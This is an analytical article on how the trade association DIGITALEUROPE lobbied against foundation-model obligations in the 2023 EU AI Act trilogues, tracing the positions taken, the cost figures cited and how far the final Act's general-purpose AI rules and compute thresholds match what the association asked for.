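# DIGITALEUROPE's lobbying against foundation-model rules in the 2023 AI Act trilogues

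## DIGITALEUROPE and the dispute over foundation models up to autumn 2023

DIGITALEUROPE is a trade association in Brussels that lobbies for the digital industry. In the second half of 2023, while the EU institutions negotiated the final text of the Artificial Intelligence Act, the EU's general law on AI, it took part in a dispute over foundation models. These are AI models trained on broad data that other firms can adapt to many tasks, such as the models behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. The European Parliament wanted to put duties on the developers of these models regardless of how the models were later used. DIGITALEUROPE wanted the law to regulate high-risk uses of AI and require little more than transparency from model developers.

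Negotiators also used the term "general-purpose AI" (GPAI), an older and looser term for AI that can serve many purposes. The final Act uses "general-purpose AI models" instead of "foundation models", the more common term in the 2023 debate.

### The association and its members

DIGITALEUROPE (2024) counted 41 national trade associations and 109 corporations as members, and said that it represented over 46,000 businesses. The national associations include Bitkom in Germany and numeum in France. In November 2023, Reuters named Airbus, Apple, Ericsson, Google and SAP among the corporate members. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl is the association's Director General. Each corporate member has one vote regardless of size. In June 2023, members elected an executive board of ten companies and ten national associations (DIGITALEUROPE, 2023). Five of the companies were European (Nokia, Ericsson, Siemens, Schneider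 Electric and SAP) and five were American (Google, Microsoft, Cisco, Dell and Rockwell Automation).

DIGITALEUROPE's membership list (2021) included Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft, but also HSBC, Visa and Bayer, which seem more likely to buy a large model than to build one. A rule that shifts a duty from the maker of a model to its user therefore shifts costs from some members to others. The association later disagreed publicly about whom it represents with Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that researches and campaigns against corporate lobbying.

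### Trilogues

The Commission proposes EU laws, and the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each adopt a position on the proposal. The three then usually settle the final wording in trilogues, which European Sources Online described in *Ombudsman opens investigation to promote transparency of ‘trilogues’* (2015) as informal negotiations aimed at early agreement. The meetings are closed, and Darbishire complained in *Access Info Europe welcomes European Ombudsman investigation into excessive secrecy of “trilogues”* (2015) that the public could hardly find out who attended, what was on the agenda or which documents the negotiators were using.

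The European Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, investigated and in July 2016 asked the institutions to publish more information, including dates, summary agendas and the names of decision-makers, according to *Ombudsman calls for more trilogues transparency* (2016), a press release carried by Wired-Gov. She asked only that the documents tracking the main stages of a negotiation be published soon after it ended, which is too late for anyone hoping to influence it.

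Much of the public evidence on the AI Act talks therefore comes from leaks, lobbyists' own papers and freedom of information requests. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*, for example, draws partly on company papers the group obtained from the Swedish government. Members of the European Parliament do not have to answer freedom of information requests about their meetings.

### Three starting positions

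The Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI by use. It would have banned a few practices, such as social scoring, and put strict requirements on a list of high-risk uses in areas like education, employment and law enforcement. Providers of high-risk systems would have had to complete a conformity assessment, a check against the law's requirements, before selling them. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose AI. According to Council minutes quoted in *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (Schyns, 2023), a report for Corporate Europe Observatory, the Commission had seen no need to define such systems "as only high-risk use is regulated."

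In May 2022 France, which then chaired the Council, circulated a text that defined general-purpose AI, as Agence Europe reported in *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. According to Schyns, the text also set requirements for providers that were lighter than those for high-risk systems and had providers check their own compliance. Some states welcomed this, while others wanted the law to leave out general-purpose AI altogether.

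The position that the Council adopted on 6 December 2022 postponed the decision on how certain high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose AI that might be built into high-risk systems. A later implementing act, a form of secondary legislation, would specify this after a consultation and an impact assessment, so the requirements would not apply directly (Council of the EU, 2022). On its page for *The lobbying ghost in the machine*, Corporate Europe Observatory attributed the postponement to a "lobby blitz" by large technology companies. The timing is consistent with this, but Schyns acknowledged that the Council's secrecy made it difficult to establish how the lobbying had worked.

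OpenAI had released ChatGPT shortly before the Council's vote, and the Parliament wrote its position in the months of excitement that followed. In March 2023 its two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed classifying as high-risk any system that produced complex text without human oversight. Axel Voss, a conservative member, objected that this would cover many harmless activities. The Parliament settled on a narrower approach, which did not automatically label general-purpose AI as high-risk but set separate duties for foundation models. It adopted this text in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary.

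The duties stood in a new Article 28b. Under the wording that the European Parliament adopted, the developer of a foundation model had to do the following, most of it before release:

- identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks that remained;
- train only on datasets under appropriate data governance, which included examining the sources for suitability and bias;
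- reach appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, safety and cybersecurity, and test for them with the involvement of independent experts;
- reduce energy use and waste, and make energy consumption measurable;
- write technical documentation and instructions that would let firms further down the value chain meet their own duties, and keep the documentation available to authorities for ten years;
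- run a quality management system and register the model in an EU database.

Developers of generative models, which produce text, images, audio or video, also had to meet the transparency rules, so that people would know that AI had generated the content. They had to build in safeguards against illegal output and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

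Article 28b's requirements applied whether the developer sold the model alone, embedded it in a product, offered it as an online service or gave it away under an open-source licence. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's report *Byte by byte*, Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a civil liberties network, nonetheless thought the text much less broad than the Parliament's earlier work on general-purpose AI. The report also cited a Stanford University study which found that existing providers largely fell short of the proposed requirements, especially on copyrighted data and energy.

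### A bank and its model supplier

Suppose a bank uses another company's foundation model to build software that scores loan applicants. DIGITALEUROPE itself called credit scoring a high-risk use in *AI Act trilogues* (2023). The bank puts the software into service under its own name, so the law treats the bank as the provider. The two approaches differ in the obligations they place on the model's developer.

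| Task | Use-based law alone | With Article 28b added |
|---|---|---|
| Look for foreseeable risks in the model before release | No duty on the developer | Model developer |
| Examine the model's training data for bias | No duty on the developer; the bank answers for the finished tool | Model developer |
| Give the bank technical documentation on the model | Developer, if the contract provides for it | Developer, by law |
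| Manage the risks of the scoring tool and complete its conformity assessment | Bank | Bank |
| Arrange human oversight of the scoring | Bank | Bank |

The bank's own duties barely change. If the model has learned from its training data to link skin colour with low credit scores, an example Schyns used to illustrate bias in AI, the use-based law requires the bank to find and correct the fault, even though the bank never saw the data. The Mozilla Foundation's *The AI Act foundation models from gridlock to go ahead* argued for model-level obligations on the grounds that some risks arise while a developer builds the model, and a small firm downstream may be unable to repair them.

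Industry objected, with some justification, that a developer does not know its model will end up scoring loans. In a 2022 letter that Schyns quoted, Microsoft told the Council that there was "no way" to comply with the high-risk requirements without knowing a tool's purpose. This is a strong objection to the Council's plan, which would have applied rules for specific uses to tools that had none. It is weaker against Article 28b, because a developer can examine its training data and write documentation without knowing that a bank will use the model. The objection applies directly only to the duty to identify "reasonably foreseeable" risks, and that wording limits how much a developer has to anticipate.

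### What DIGITALEUROPE said before the trilogues

DIGITALEUROPE had taken a position on who should carry the AI Act's obligations before the dispute over foundation models began. In August 2021, in its first response to the Commission's proposal, it supported the focus on high-risk uses and did not mention general-purpose AI. It argued that a provider could not foresee every use of its system and asked for "the freedom of the parties to allocate responsibilities through contractual obligations."

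On 5 December 2022, the day before the Council adopted its position, DIGITALEUROPE repeated the request in a *Joint Statement* (2022) with its national associations. They wrote that lawmakers had to give "the right responsibilities to the right actor" in the value chain, which runs from the model's developer to the companies that build products on it and those that use the products. Corporate Europe Observatory quoted this line two months later. Schyns reported that the association meant it "especially" for general-purpose AI, and counted DIGITALEUROPE among the business groups that wanted such AI out of the law. That overstates the document, which called for further work on the allocation of duties, "including recent developments on general-purpose AI", but did not request an exemption. Bitkom, one of DIGITALEUROPE's German members, went further in its *Comment on the Council's General Approach*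 (2022). It opposed including general-purpose AI in the Act at all, because doing so "undermines the risk-based approach", industry's usual name for regulating by use.

Contractual freedom could still have favoured the model developers. A bank the size of HSBC can negotiate with Google over how to divide responsibilities, but a start-up probably has to accept the terms it is offered. The Parliament evidently saw this danger. Article 28a of its text made unfair terms non-binding when a supplier of components for a high-risk system imposed them on a small firm. The text also required foundation-model developers to provide documentation, information on capabilities, technical access or other assistance to companies that had integrated their models directly into high-risk systems.

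DIGITALEUROPE at first responded calmly to the Parliament's text. After the committee vote in May, Bonefeld-Dahl said in DIGITALEUROPE's *Reaction to the AI Act vote in committee* (2023) that "at first glance" the text struck a good balance. In June, in DIGITALEUROPE's *'A text we can work with'* (2023), she approved of how, as she read it, the text divided obligations for general-purpose AI, with most falling on the deployers of high-risk uses. She objected mainly to two extra assessments, one on fundamental rights and one on sustainability. The association warned that the late discussions on general-purpose systems might bring more companies into scope, but it did not single out Article 28b. It made more detailed demands in a position paper of 16 October and a joint statement in November.

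### The tiered approach

By July 2023 the negotiators had agreed politically on less controversial matters, such as the obligations of providers and users of high-risk systems, according to DLA Piper's *EU AI Act update latest developments and potential roadblocks ahead* (2023). The rules for foundation models were still unsettled. At the trilogue of 2 and 3 October the Commission suggested a two-tier compromise, apparently only orally. All foundation models would follow a set of good practices such as documentation and testing, and those with "significant impact" would face further requirements, such as third-party audits. Nobody had set the threshold for the second tier, though one source thought that "size could be a criterion". These details come from Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023), which relayed a newsletter's quotation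 of a report in the news service Contexte, based on unnamed sources.

Two weeks later there was a document. Spain, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2023, circulated possible compromises on 17 October, and Euractiv's *AI Act* (2023) reported that governments were heading towards a tiered approach. There were now three tiers, as the European AI Forum described them in *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023):

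- every foundation model would carry transparency requirements, among them documentation of the model and its training, and results of internal red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave);
- "very capable" foundation models, which the law would identify by computing power, would carry additional duties such as red-teaming by vetted outsiders;
- general-purpose systems in wide use would form a third group, which the law would identify by their number of registered business or retail users.

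The thresholds drew immediate criticism. Google argued in *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) that two models trained with equal computing power could differ greatly in safety if only one developer had screened its data and tested the result. It compared the tiers to judging cars by details of their production instead of by crash tests. It also considered user numbers a poor measure, since a system with few users could do great harm if those users made decisions in critical sectors. Google wanted to drop the third tier and limit binding rules to general-purpose AI in high-risk applications, with a code of practice for the most advanced models. But it conceded that scale and capability were correlated when the architecture, training algorithm and data stayed the same. Since the second tier was meant to catch very capable models,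 this concession supports using computing power as a first filter, even if it is a poor measure of risk.

Some European developers disagreed with Google. The European AI Forum, writing with the AI companies Aleph Alpha, Lengoo and Nyonic, rejected the computing threshold too, and complained of bureaucracy. Yet it proposed model-level obligations, with documentation duties and internal red-teaming for every foundation model. The obligations for closed models would have been fairly heavy, because their developers would also have faced outside red-teaming before release and independent audits afterwards.

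When the negotiators met again on 24 October, agreement on the tiers seemed close. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), the Parliament had given up its plan for uniform rules on all foundation models, and the stricter duties would have fallen mainly on the leading providers, most of them from outside Europe.

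## What DIGITALEUROPE asked for in October and November 2023

DIGITALEUROPE set out its detailed demands in a position paper dated 16 October 2023, the day before Spain circulated its tiers in writing. On 23 November it published a much shorter joint statement with 32 national associations. In both texts it wanted the law to regulate high-risk uses. It still allowed for some duties on foundation-model developers in the October paper, but supported only transparency in the November statement.

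### The October paper

In the paper, DIGITALEUROPE compared the negotiating positions of the Parliament and the Council and criticised both on general-purpose AI. It conceded that it was "challenging to predict" which position would regulate such AI effectively without stifling innovation. It pointed out that the Commission's impact assessment had not analysed rules for general-purpose AI and that there was little data on what the rules would cost.

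DIGITALEUROPE objected that the Council's text could extend the high-risk requirements to any general-purpose system that "may be used" in a high-risk way. It acknowledged that developers could avoid this by explicitly excluding high-risk uses, but much would still depend on a later decision by the Commission. DIGITALEUROPE wanted the full requirements to apply only to systems with a high-risk use. It considered deployers, the companies that put a system to use, best placed to meet them. Model developers would help with documentation and information, and the two could settle the details by contract.

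DIGITALEUROPE's criticism of the Parliament's Article 28b was more qualified. It wrote that most of the proposed duties "risk being disproportionate" because they applied regardless of the level of risk, while many companies were only beginning to explore foundation models. But it accepted that some risk management, due process, data governance and cybersecurity was essential. It wanted such duties to be "high-level, indicative and aligned with the state of the art", and to cover only what a developer could reasonably address during design and development, which conceded that some risks are within the developer's control. The word "indicative" leaves it unclear whether DIGITALEUROPE would have accepted binding duties.

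It also asked for changes that would have reduced developers' duties further:

- an exemption for foundation models released under open-source "or similarly permissive licences", with only minimal provisions for their developers;
- no duty to disclose copyrighted training data;
- transparency and content-safety rules for generative AI that varied with the use, and that deployers would fulfil where relevant;
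- less emphasis on labelling AI-generated text, since users often edit it;
- a review of existing environmental standards before any rule on the energy efficiency of models.

DIGITALEUROPE defended the open-source exemption by arguing that few companies can afford to train a foundation model, so European researchers need access to models trained by others. It did not define "similarly permissive", a phrase that would have extended the exemption beyond open-source licences.

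Elsewhere it often preferred the Parliament's text to the Council's. It praised the rule that a company takes on the provider's duties if its modifications make a system high-risk. It also supported a single supervisory authority in each country and a right to challenge that authority's decisions. As in June, it opposed the fundamental rights impact assessment for deployers as duplicative.

DIGITALEUROPE drafted a new test for high-risk systems but offered no replacement wording for Article 28b. Under the test, a system would count as high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, and also either made decisions autonomously or materially influenced them. Companies that judged their systems to fall below this threshold would document the assessment and show it to authorities on request. Under the Parliament's text, they would have had to notify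 the authorities, who could object within three months.

Finally, DIGITALEUROPE wanted at least 48 months between the law's adoption and its application, so that standards bodies could finish the technical standards companies would use to prove compliance. It cited the EU's medical device rules, whose transition the Commission had proposed to extend by at least three and a half years because of problems with product assessments. This precedent is reasonable for high-risk products that need outside certification, but weaker for Article 28b, which did not require it.

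### The November statement

The joint statement, *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance*, was more urgent. DIGITALEUROPE and its co-signatories asked lawmakers not to regulate Europe's new foundation-model companies "out of existence before they get a chance to scale". They supported "recent moves by Member States" to limit the rules for foundation models to "transparency standards". They did not define these standards or name the states, but Foo (2023), reporting for Reuters, took the passage as support for the joint proposal by France, Germany and Italy.

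The signatories wanted the Act to keep its original focus on high-risk uses, and wrote that it should not treat all AI software without an intended purpose as high-risk. DIGITALEUROPE had made the same complaint in October about the Council's 2022 text, where it was partly justified. Neither Article 28b nor the tiers under discussion in November would have treated all such software as high-risk.

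The objection to the tiers was new, since DIGITALEUROPE had not discussed them in its October paper. The signatories dismissed "very capable" and "high-impact" models as a concept that "cannot be measured and is not future proof", but gave no reasons. Regulators can count users and calculate computing power but, as Google had argued, neither is closely related to risk.

Others in the industry were less categorical. The *Joint letter from European industry players* (2023), also from November, called for experts to discuss which evaluations should determine whether a model is in scope. In December, European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized technology companies, proposed thresholds based on computing power, end users and business users in *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation*.

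DIGITALEUROPE repeated its October wording on the value chain almost exactly. It said the rules should focus on "information sharing, cooperation and compliance support", and companies should be free to allocate responsibilities among themselves.

The signatories considered existing copyright law sufficient. Article 4 of the EU's Copyright Directive lets developers copy works for text and data mining unless the rightsholder has opted out. But authors can hardly check whether a developer respected their opt-out if they cannot find out what it trained on. The summary of training data in Article 28b would have helped them check.

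The last demand was to remove overlaps with sector-specific laws, such as the Medical Devices Regulation. DIGITALEUROPE had explained the problem better in October. Under the draft Act, the bodies that already certify medical devices would have needed a new designation, and manufacturers might have faced two sets of incident-reporting rules. A spokesperson for Siemens Healthineers, a DIGITALEUROPE member, told Reuters that medical companies were "simply collateral damage". The complaint is substantial, but it mostly concerns the high-risk rules, and manufacturers would have faced the overlap even if the Act had not covered foundation models.

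DIGITALEUROPE's position on foundation models hardened between October and November. In October it had called risk management, data governance and cybersecurity essential, but by November they no longer appeared among the duties it would accept. For the bank that builds a loan-scoring tool, the October position left room for some general expectations about how the model's developer handled its data. The November position would have given the bank information about the model and little else. The November statement also omits the open-source exemption and the 48 months, but it is only three pages long, so these omissions may mean little. Its explicit support for transparency alone is harder to explain by length. A likely reason for the change is that three large governments had come out against binding rules in the meantime, so DIGITALEUROPE no longer needed to offer a compromise.

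### Signatories and other industry letters

All 32 co-signatories were members of DIGITALEUROPE, and no individual company signed. Nine of its 41 national associations did not sign, including techUK and Belgium's Agoria. The 33 signatures therefore show broad agreement within one federation, not 33 independent endorsements.

The signatories also claimed that "a broad alliance of industry and civil society" supported the risk-based approach. This is only loosely true, because many campaigners wanted the law to grade duties by risk but did not conclude that it should spare model developers. The Mozilla Foundation announced a policy brief in which researchers including Timnit Gebru and Sarah Myers West argued for regulating general-purpose AI throughout its life cycle and against exempting its original developers. Another 57 people and institutions signed the brief.

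Other groups organised two similar letters that autumn. CCIA Europe, a lobby group for computer and internet companies, led the first, the *Joint industry call for a risk-based AI Act that truly fosters innovation* (2023) of 29 September. Its 15 signatories wanted the Act to cover foundation models only when companies used them for high-risk applications, and to let developers forbid such uses. Four of DIGITALEUROPE's national members signed both this letter and DIGITALEUROPE's own November statement: AFNUM from France, Anitec-Assinform from Italy, Infobalt from Lithuania and Digital Poland.

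The second letter, the *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* (2023), followed on 27 November. CCIA signed again, along with BSA, the Developers Alliance, DOT Europe, eco and ITI. None of these six appears on DIGITALEUROPE's membership list from October, but the letter shares a passage on copyright with DIGITALEUROPE's October paper, including the claim that "additional legal complexity is out of place in the AI Act". One group may have copied from the other, or both from a common draft. The six associations went slightly further than DIGITALEUROPE on information sharing, as they wanted the Act itself to set up a mechanism for it.

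### The €300,000 estimate

The signatories of the November statement wrote that, according to "the Commission's own data", a company with 50 employees could face compliance costs of "well over €300,000" for a single AI-enabled product. They cited page 153 of *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which the think tank CEPS and two consultancies wrote for the Commission. That page gives a first-year cost of between €216,000 and €319,000, so the signatories took the top of the range and exaggerated it somewhat.

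The range applies to companies without a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for controlling how they develop and check their products. Renda and colleagues estimated €159,000 to €202,000 for a company of the same size that already has such a system.

Both estimates derive from a single case. Koen Cobbaert, an expert on health software at Philips, described the costs for a company with 100 employees that launches one medical device in the EU. Renda and colleagues divided his figures into fixed costs and costs that vary with the number of staff, and scaled them down for smaller companies:

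total cost = fixed cost + variable cost × (employees ÷ 100)

At the upper end, fixed costs are about €235,600 and variable costs about €165,800, which gives roughly €318,500 for 50 employees. This includes €71,400 for an annual audit and a full-time employee to oversee compliance. Six of the 11 people who gave feedback at an expert workshop considered Cobbaert's numbers the most realistic. Renda and colleagues left out external legal advice and the cost of delayed market entry, so some companies could pay more.

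The larger problem is that these costs arise only for high-risk systems. The study's team had already explained this in CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), after the Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, put the cost for a small business at up to €400,000. Only providers of high-risk systems needed a quality management system, and a company would bear the full cost only if it had none. Compliance would then cost less for its later products. CEPS still called these "relevant costs, especially for SMEs". The Center had at least specified a high-risk product that required a quality management system. Two years later, DIGITALEUROPE left out both conditions, and ITPro's *European AI startups risk being "regulated out of existence"* repeated the figure without them.

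How many companies would lack such a system is disputed. Commission staff thought most AI makers already had one and that counting its cost was "misleading", according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). Ben Mueller, who wrote the Center's study, answered that the debate depended on how much AI the law would classify as high-risk. Renda and colleagues assumed 10%. DIGITALEUROPE had cited the same assumption in October, with the reasonable caveat that the share would be far higher in medical technology.

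The estimate is also not evidence against rules for foundation models. It predates Article 28b by two years, and DIGITALEUROPE itself had noted in October that the Commission's impact assessment did not cover rules for general-purpose AI. The costs come from the high-risk requirements, which the signatories wanted to keep as the core of the Act. Limiting the model developer's duties to transparency would not have lowered those costs for the company with 50 employees, and might have raised them. Renda and colleagues considered a company that buys an AI system and builds it unchanged into a product. They concluded that it would be cheaper for the system's developer to obtain the certification, because the developer might sell the same system to other customers.

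### AI adoption and unicorns

The signatories also wrote that only 8% of European companies used AI, far below the Commission's target of 75% for 2030. The 8% was correct. The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* cites the EU statistics agency's figures of 7.7% in 2021 and 8.1% in 2023 for companies with at least ten employees. The comparison with the target is less sound, because Ideal-ist, a network that advises on EU research funding, lists the target as 75% of companies using "cloud, AI or big data". A company that only rents cloud storage could therefore count towards it. DIGITALEUROPE's own manifesto, *EUROPE 2030*, likewise described a target for all three technologies. However, the Commission's progress tables also measure AI on its own against 75%.

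AI adoption rose to 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. This does not prove the Act harmless, because its high-risk rules did not yet apply. Euronews (2026) reported that companies surveyed by Eurostat in 2025 gave legal uncertainty as one of the main reasons they did not use AI, along with a lack of expertise and concerns about data privacy. This gives some support to DIGITALEUROPE's wish for simpler rules, but it does not show how duties should be divided between developers and deployers.

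The claim that barely 3% of the world's AI unicorns (private start-ups worth at least $1 billion) come from the EU is harder to check. The footnote links to a general list of unicorns from CB Insights, a market research company. The signatories did not explain which companies they counted as AI companies or when they counted them. Even if the figure is right, it describes an industry that grew before the Act existed, so it cannot show what the Act would do.

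### Who can fix the model?

DIGITALEUROPE's case for regulating uses does not depend on these numbers, because the same model can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. Renda and colleagues reviewed the evidence on harm to fundamental rights and concluded that the risks of AI are "heavily dependent on the context and the specific use". DIGITALEUROPE contrasted a customer service chatbot with a tool for medical diagnosis. A single set of duties for the model behind both would probably be too strict for the chatbot or too lax for the diagnostic tool. A law that regulates uses can impose strict duties on the diagnostic tool alone, and will still apply if its maker replaces the foundation model with newer technology. It also spares start-ups that train models for harmless purposes from those duties.

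Small companies objected that a law that puts the duties on whoever builds the final product may require things that company cannot do. European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators* went through the high-risk requirements one by one. A small company that accesses a large model over the internet does not have the source data, so it cannot check the data for bias. It cannot write full technical documentation or build accuracy and robustness into the model. It also cannot guarantee that the developer managed risks properly, and has to rely on the developer's good faith. The Alliance added that checking the model once is cheaper, because a handful of companies develop such models and potentially hundreds build on them.

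DIGITALEUROPE's remedy of information sharing meets only part of this objection. With good documentation, a small company could learn that a model performs badly for some groups of people. It could then restrict its product or look for another supplier, but it could not retrain the model. Renda and colleagues, whose study DIGITALEUROPE used for its cost figure, warned that failures in the initial data can cause errors for as long as a system is in use. A contract could require the developer to correct them, if the small company had enough bargaining power to get that term.

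Before the trilogue of 6 December, the Alliance welcomed lighter treatment for models from start-ups and medium-sized companies but asked for independent conformity assessments of the dominant ones. Its president, Oliver Grün, otherwise agreed with DIGITALEUROPE that the law should regulate applications according to risk. This position addresses DIGITALEUROPE's stated worry about young European companies and leaves most of the burden on large developers, several of which are DIGITALEUROPE members.

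Each argument holds for a different kind of risk. A bank that uses a model to score loans decides whether its staff review the scores, but only the model's developer can examine the training data. In October DIGITALEUROPE had proposed a principle that fits this division, that requirements for models should match the risks "within the control of the model developer", but it did not repeat it in November.

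## The French, German and Italian proposal, the December deal and DIGITALEUROPE's response

In late October the negotiators had seemed close to agreement on the tiered approach. By 10 November the entire AI Act was at risk because France, backed by Germany and Italy, opposed any regulation of foundation models, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported that the three governments circulated an alternative on 18 November. DIGITALEUROPE published its joint statement on 23 November, and the negotiators reached a deal on 8 December.

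Some governments had objected earlier. In an October position paper, Bitkom (2023) welcomed a paper by France, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia and Ireland, and a statement by the German government. According to Bitkom, both aimed to remove foundation models from the Act and regulate general-purpose AI systems instead.

### The joint non-paper

France, Germany and Italy opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), a non-paper, as diplomats call an informal position paper. The mandatory part was a model card, a document in which the developer describes how a model works and what it can and cannot do. The governments said it could include, for example, the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), intended uses, results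 of studies on bias, and red-teaming for security.

An AI governance body could write guidelines and check the model cards. Companies could report breaches to this body, which would publish suspected violations. There would be no sanctions at first. The EU could introduce them if developers repeatedly broke the transparency requirements and did not correct the problem, but only after an impact assessment and an observation period of unspecified length.

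DIGITALEUROPE's demands overlapped with this proposal but were not identical to it.

| Subject | DIGITALEUROPE's joint statement | Joint non-paper |
|---|---|---|
| What the Act should regulate | High-risk uses, not specific technologies | Applications of AI, not the technology |
| Duties for foundation models | Transparency standards, left undefined | Model cards, with codes of conduct on transparency and security |
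| Stricter tier for the most capable models | Opposed as impossible to measure | Opposed, with no specific reason |
| Sanctions | No position | None at first, possible after repeated breaches |
| Value chain | Information sharing; companies allocate responsibilities themselves | Information sharing; no position on allocation |
| Copyright | Existing law is sufficient | No position |
| Overlap with sector-specific laws | Remove it | No position |

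The governments asked somewhat more of developers than DIGITALEUROPE did. They wanted the codes to protect models against abuse, which goes beyond transparency, and they left open the possibility of sanctions. When DIGITALEUROPE's signatories supported "recent moves by Member States" to limit the rules to transparency, they described the proposal as narrower than it was. Reuters still had good reason to report the statement as support for the three governments, since the signatories also opposed tiers. The unnamed "Member States" may have included the smaller countries that had objected in October.

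Five of the 32 co-signatories came from the three countries: Bitkom and ZVEI from Germany, Numeum and AFNUM from France, and Anitec-Assinform from Italy. Bitkom had rejected the Parliament's model-level obligations outright in October, when DIGITALEUROPE still accepted some of them in principle. Bitkom argued, as Microsoft had in 2022, that a developer cannot assess risks without knowing how the model will be used. For example, the same model could be used in a skin cancer screening tool, which has to consider skin colour, and in a tool that sorts job applicants, which must ignore it. The developer could still test how the model treats skin colour and report the results, which the makers of both tools would need.

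DIGITALEUROPE endorsed a position the governments already held, so its endorsement does not show that it persuaded them. Its national members could have influenced their own governments earlier, but Corporate Europe Observatory gave most of the credit to two start-ups, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha.

### From the non-paper to the deal

A Parliament official called the non-paper "a declaration of war", Euractiv reported. Benifei, negotiating for the Parliament, had already told Agence Europe on 15 November that the law could resolve the dispute by leaving the matter to a future AI body and to implementing acts, though he did not want this. The Commission then proposed a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules overall, according to Taylor Wessing (2023).

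On 28 November Spain sent the other governments a draft for the final trilogue, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It used the final Act's term, "general-purpose AI models", and described the obligations as "very limited". All developers would have to evaluate and document their models, inform the companies building on them and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" would have further duties. The draft presumed that a model met the criteria for this category if its training had taken more than 10^26 computing operations, or if it had at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Developers could show compliance through codes of practice, and a footnote suggested mentioning model cards in the law's preamble. The draft thus kept the instruments that France, Germany and Italy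 had proposed, but as ways to meet binding duties, which the three governments had wanted to avoid.

The final trilogue began on 6 December. The negotiators lowered the computing threshold to 10^25 operations to cover more models, but required evaluation only for models with systemic risk. In *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, the law professor Hacker (2023) welcomed the duties for this group but called the minimum standards for other models "extremely toothless". Hacker wanted cybersecurity and red-teaming duties for all foundation models, and agreed with the European DIGITAL SME Alliance that it is cheaper to deal with faults in the model than in each product.

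### What the Act requires of model developers

The adopted Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires developers of general-purpose AI models to:

- write technical documentation, including information on training and testing, and give it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that build the model into their own systems enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including rightsholders' opt-outs;
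- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

The first two duties do not apply to open-source models unless they pose systemic risks. Developers of models that pose systemic risks must also assess and mitigate those risks, report serious incidents, ensure adequate cybersecurity and evaluate the models, including through adversarial testing.

For most models, DIGITALEUROPE got fairly close to the transparency rules it wanted. Article 28b would have required their developers to reduce risks, correct biased data and run a quality management system, but the Act does not. It also does not treat all AI software without an intended purpose as high-risk.

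DIGITALEUROPE failed to prevent a separate tier for the most capable models, and the Act's requirements for that tier go well beyond transparency. The association also lost on copyright.

The result on the value chain was mixed. The Act requires model developers to share information regardless of their contracts. Suppliers of components for high-risk systems must agree in writing with the system's provider what information and assistance they will give, so companies can still negotiate the details. The final text omits the Parliament's protection against unfair contract terms, which helps large suppliers more than the small firms that DIGITALEUROPE often cited.

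DIGITALEUROPE made little progress in reducing the AI Act's overlap with sector-specific laws. Medical devices and machinery remained subject to both the Act and their own safety rules, which became the association's main complaint in later years.

For the bank that builds a loan-scoring tool, the Act falls between the two approaches of 2023. The bank has a right to information about the model's capabilities and limits, and the developer must document any methods it used to detect bias. But if the model has no systemic risk, the developer does not have to remove any bias it finds.

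### Can regulators measure a "very capable" model?

DIGITALEUROPE had argued that the concept of "very capable" or "high-impact" models "cannot be measured". The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which is difficult to measure. It therefore also presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations on decimal numbers), which is easier to measure.

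A common approximation for models that process text is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the short pieces of text the model learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to work out how to correct the model.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Approximate compute | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |
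| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes |

A developer knows both numbers and can do this calculation before training begins. Both models fall below the threshold of 10^26 operations in Spain's draft but above the 10^24 that Hacker recommended, so the choice of threshold would have determined whether the rules covered them.

Regulators can measure compute, but it may be a poor proxy for capability. Better data or a better training method can produce a more capable model with the same number of operations. A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a larger one, and some models improve when they use more computing power for each answer after training. As methods improve, dangerous capabilities may appear below the threshold, and some models above it may no longer be exceptional.

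The Act partly addresses this problem. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission can change the threshold, and it can designate models below it using criteria such as the number of business users. These provisions weaken the "not future proof" objection, but they leave companies less certain which rules will apply to them.

DIGITALEUROPE later softened its view. In its *Digital simplification package* (2025), it called training compute "a useful first filter" but "not a durable standalone metric", and wanted regulators to also consider a model's generality and the context of its risks. It was discussing the threshold for classifying models as general-purpose, but the same reasoning applies to the threshold for systemic risk. BSA (2025), a software industry association, also asked the Commission for a more flexible approach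 than rigid compute thresholds.

### "At what cost?"

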